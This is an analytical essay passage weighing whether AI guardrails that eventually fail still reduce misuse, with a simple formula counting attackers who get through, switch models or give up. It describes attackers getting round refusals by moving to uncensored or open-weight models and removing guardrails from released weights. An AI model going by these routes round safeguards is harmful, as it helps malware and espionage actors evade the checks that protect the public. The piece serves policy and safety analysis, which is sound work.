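People still disagree about whether a guardrail that eventually fails protects anyone. Some argue that making attacks harder is enough to stop most attackers, who have limited time, money and skill. Others reply that attackers will move to the most weakly guarded model, or to an open-weight model with no guardrail.

There is good evidence that guardrails can make misuse harder. FAR.AI's tests found very large differences between models, and the botnet operator in the Talos logs struggled to improve the tool once the model began refusing. But the fact that one product is harder to misuse doesn't show that fewer attacks take place.

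There is also good evidence that attackers can switch to models with weaker guardrails. The Talos logs include an attacker who switched to an uncensored model, and the open-weight models that Saebo and colleagues tested refused almost nothing. Davies reports much less progress in protecting models when attackers have the weights, because they can then remove the guardrails.

Attackers don't always switch to open-weight models, however. The state-sponsored group behind the 2025 espionage campaign used Claude Code even though Anthropic might notice and open-weight models were already available. This suggests that the group found the hosted product more useful, or thought its guardrails too weak to be worth avoiding. Either way, a stronger guardrail would have hindered it.

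A rough formula shows what the two sides would need to measure:

remaining misuse = share who get through + (share who switch × usefulness of the alternative)

Suppose that out of 100 people who want help with malware, 10 get past the guardrail, 60 switch to a model that is half as useful to them, and 30 give up. The remaining misuse is 10 + (60 × 0.5) = 40, compared with 100 without the guardrail. If the other model were just as useful and nobody gave up, misuse would still be 100, so the guardrail would not have reduced it. A provider can estimate how many people get through, but it can't easily track what the people who leave do next.

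Counting attackers can also be misleading, because some do more damage than others. If a guardrail stopped 95 out of 100 attackers, but the other five accounted for 80% of the potential damage, it would prevent only a fifth of that damage. Both sides could then be partly right, because the guardrail would stop most attackers but not the most dangerous ones.

Delay can be valuable even if every attacker eventually succeeds or finds another model. Anthropic and OpenAI are strengthening their safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Both companies expect to finish moving their own systems to safer standards in the first half of 2027. For those systems, a guardrail that held until the move was complete would have provided much of its benefit, even if it failed soon afterward. But the companies also point out that laboratories outside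 the United States are doing this research too, and their guardrails can't delay a discovery made with somebody else's model.
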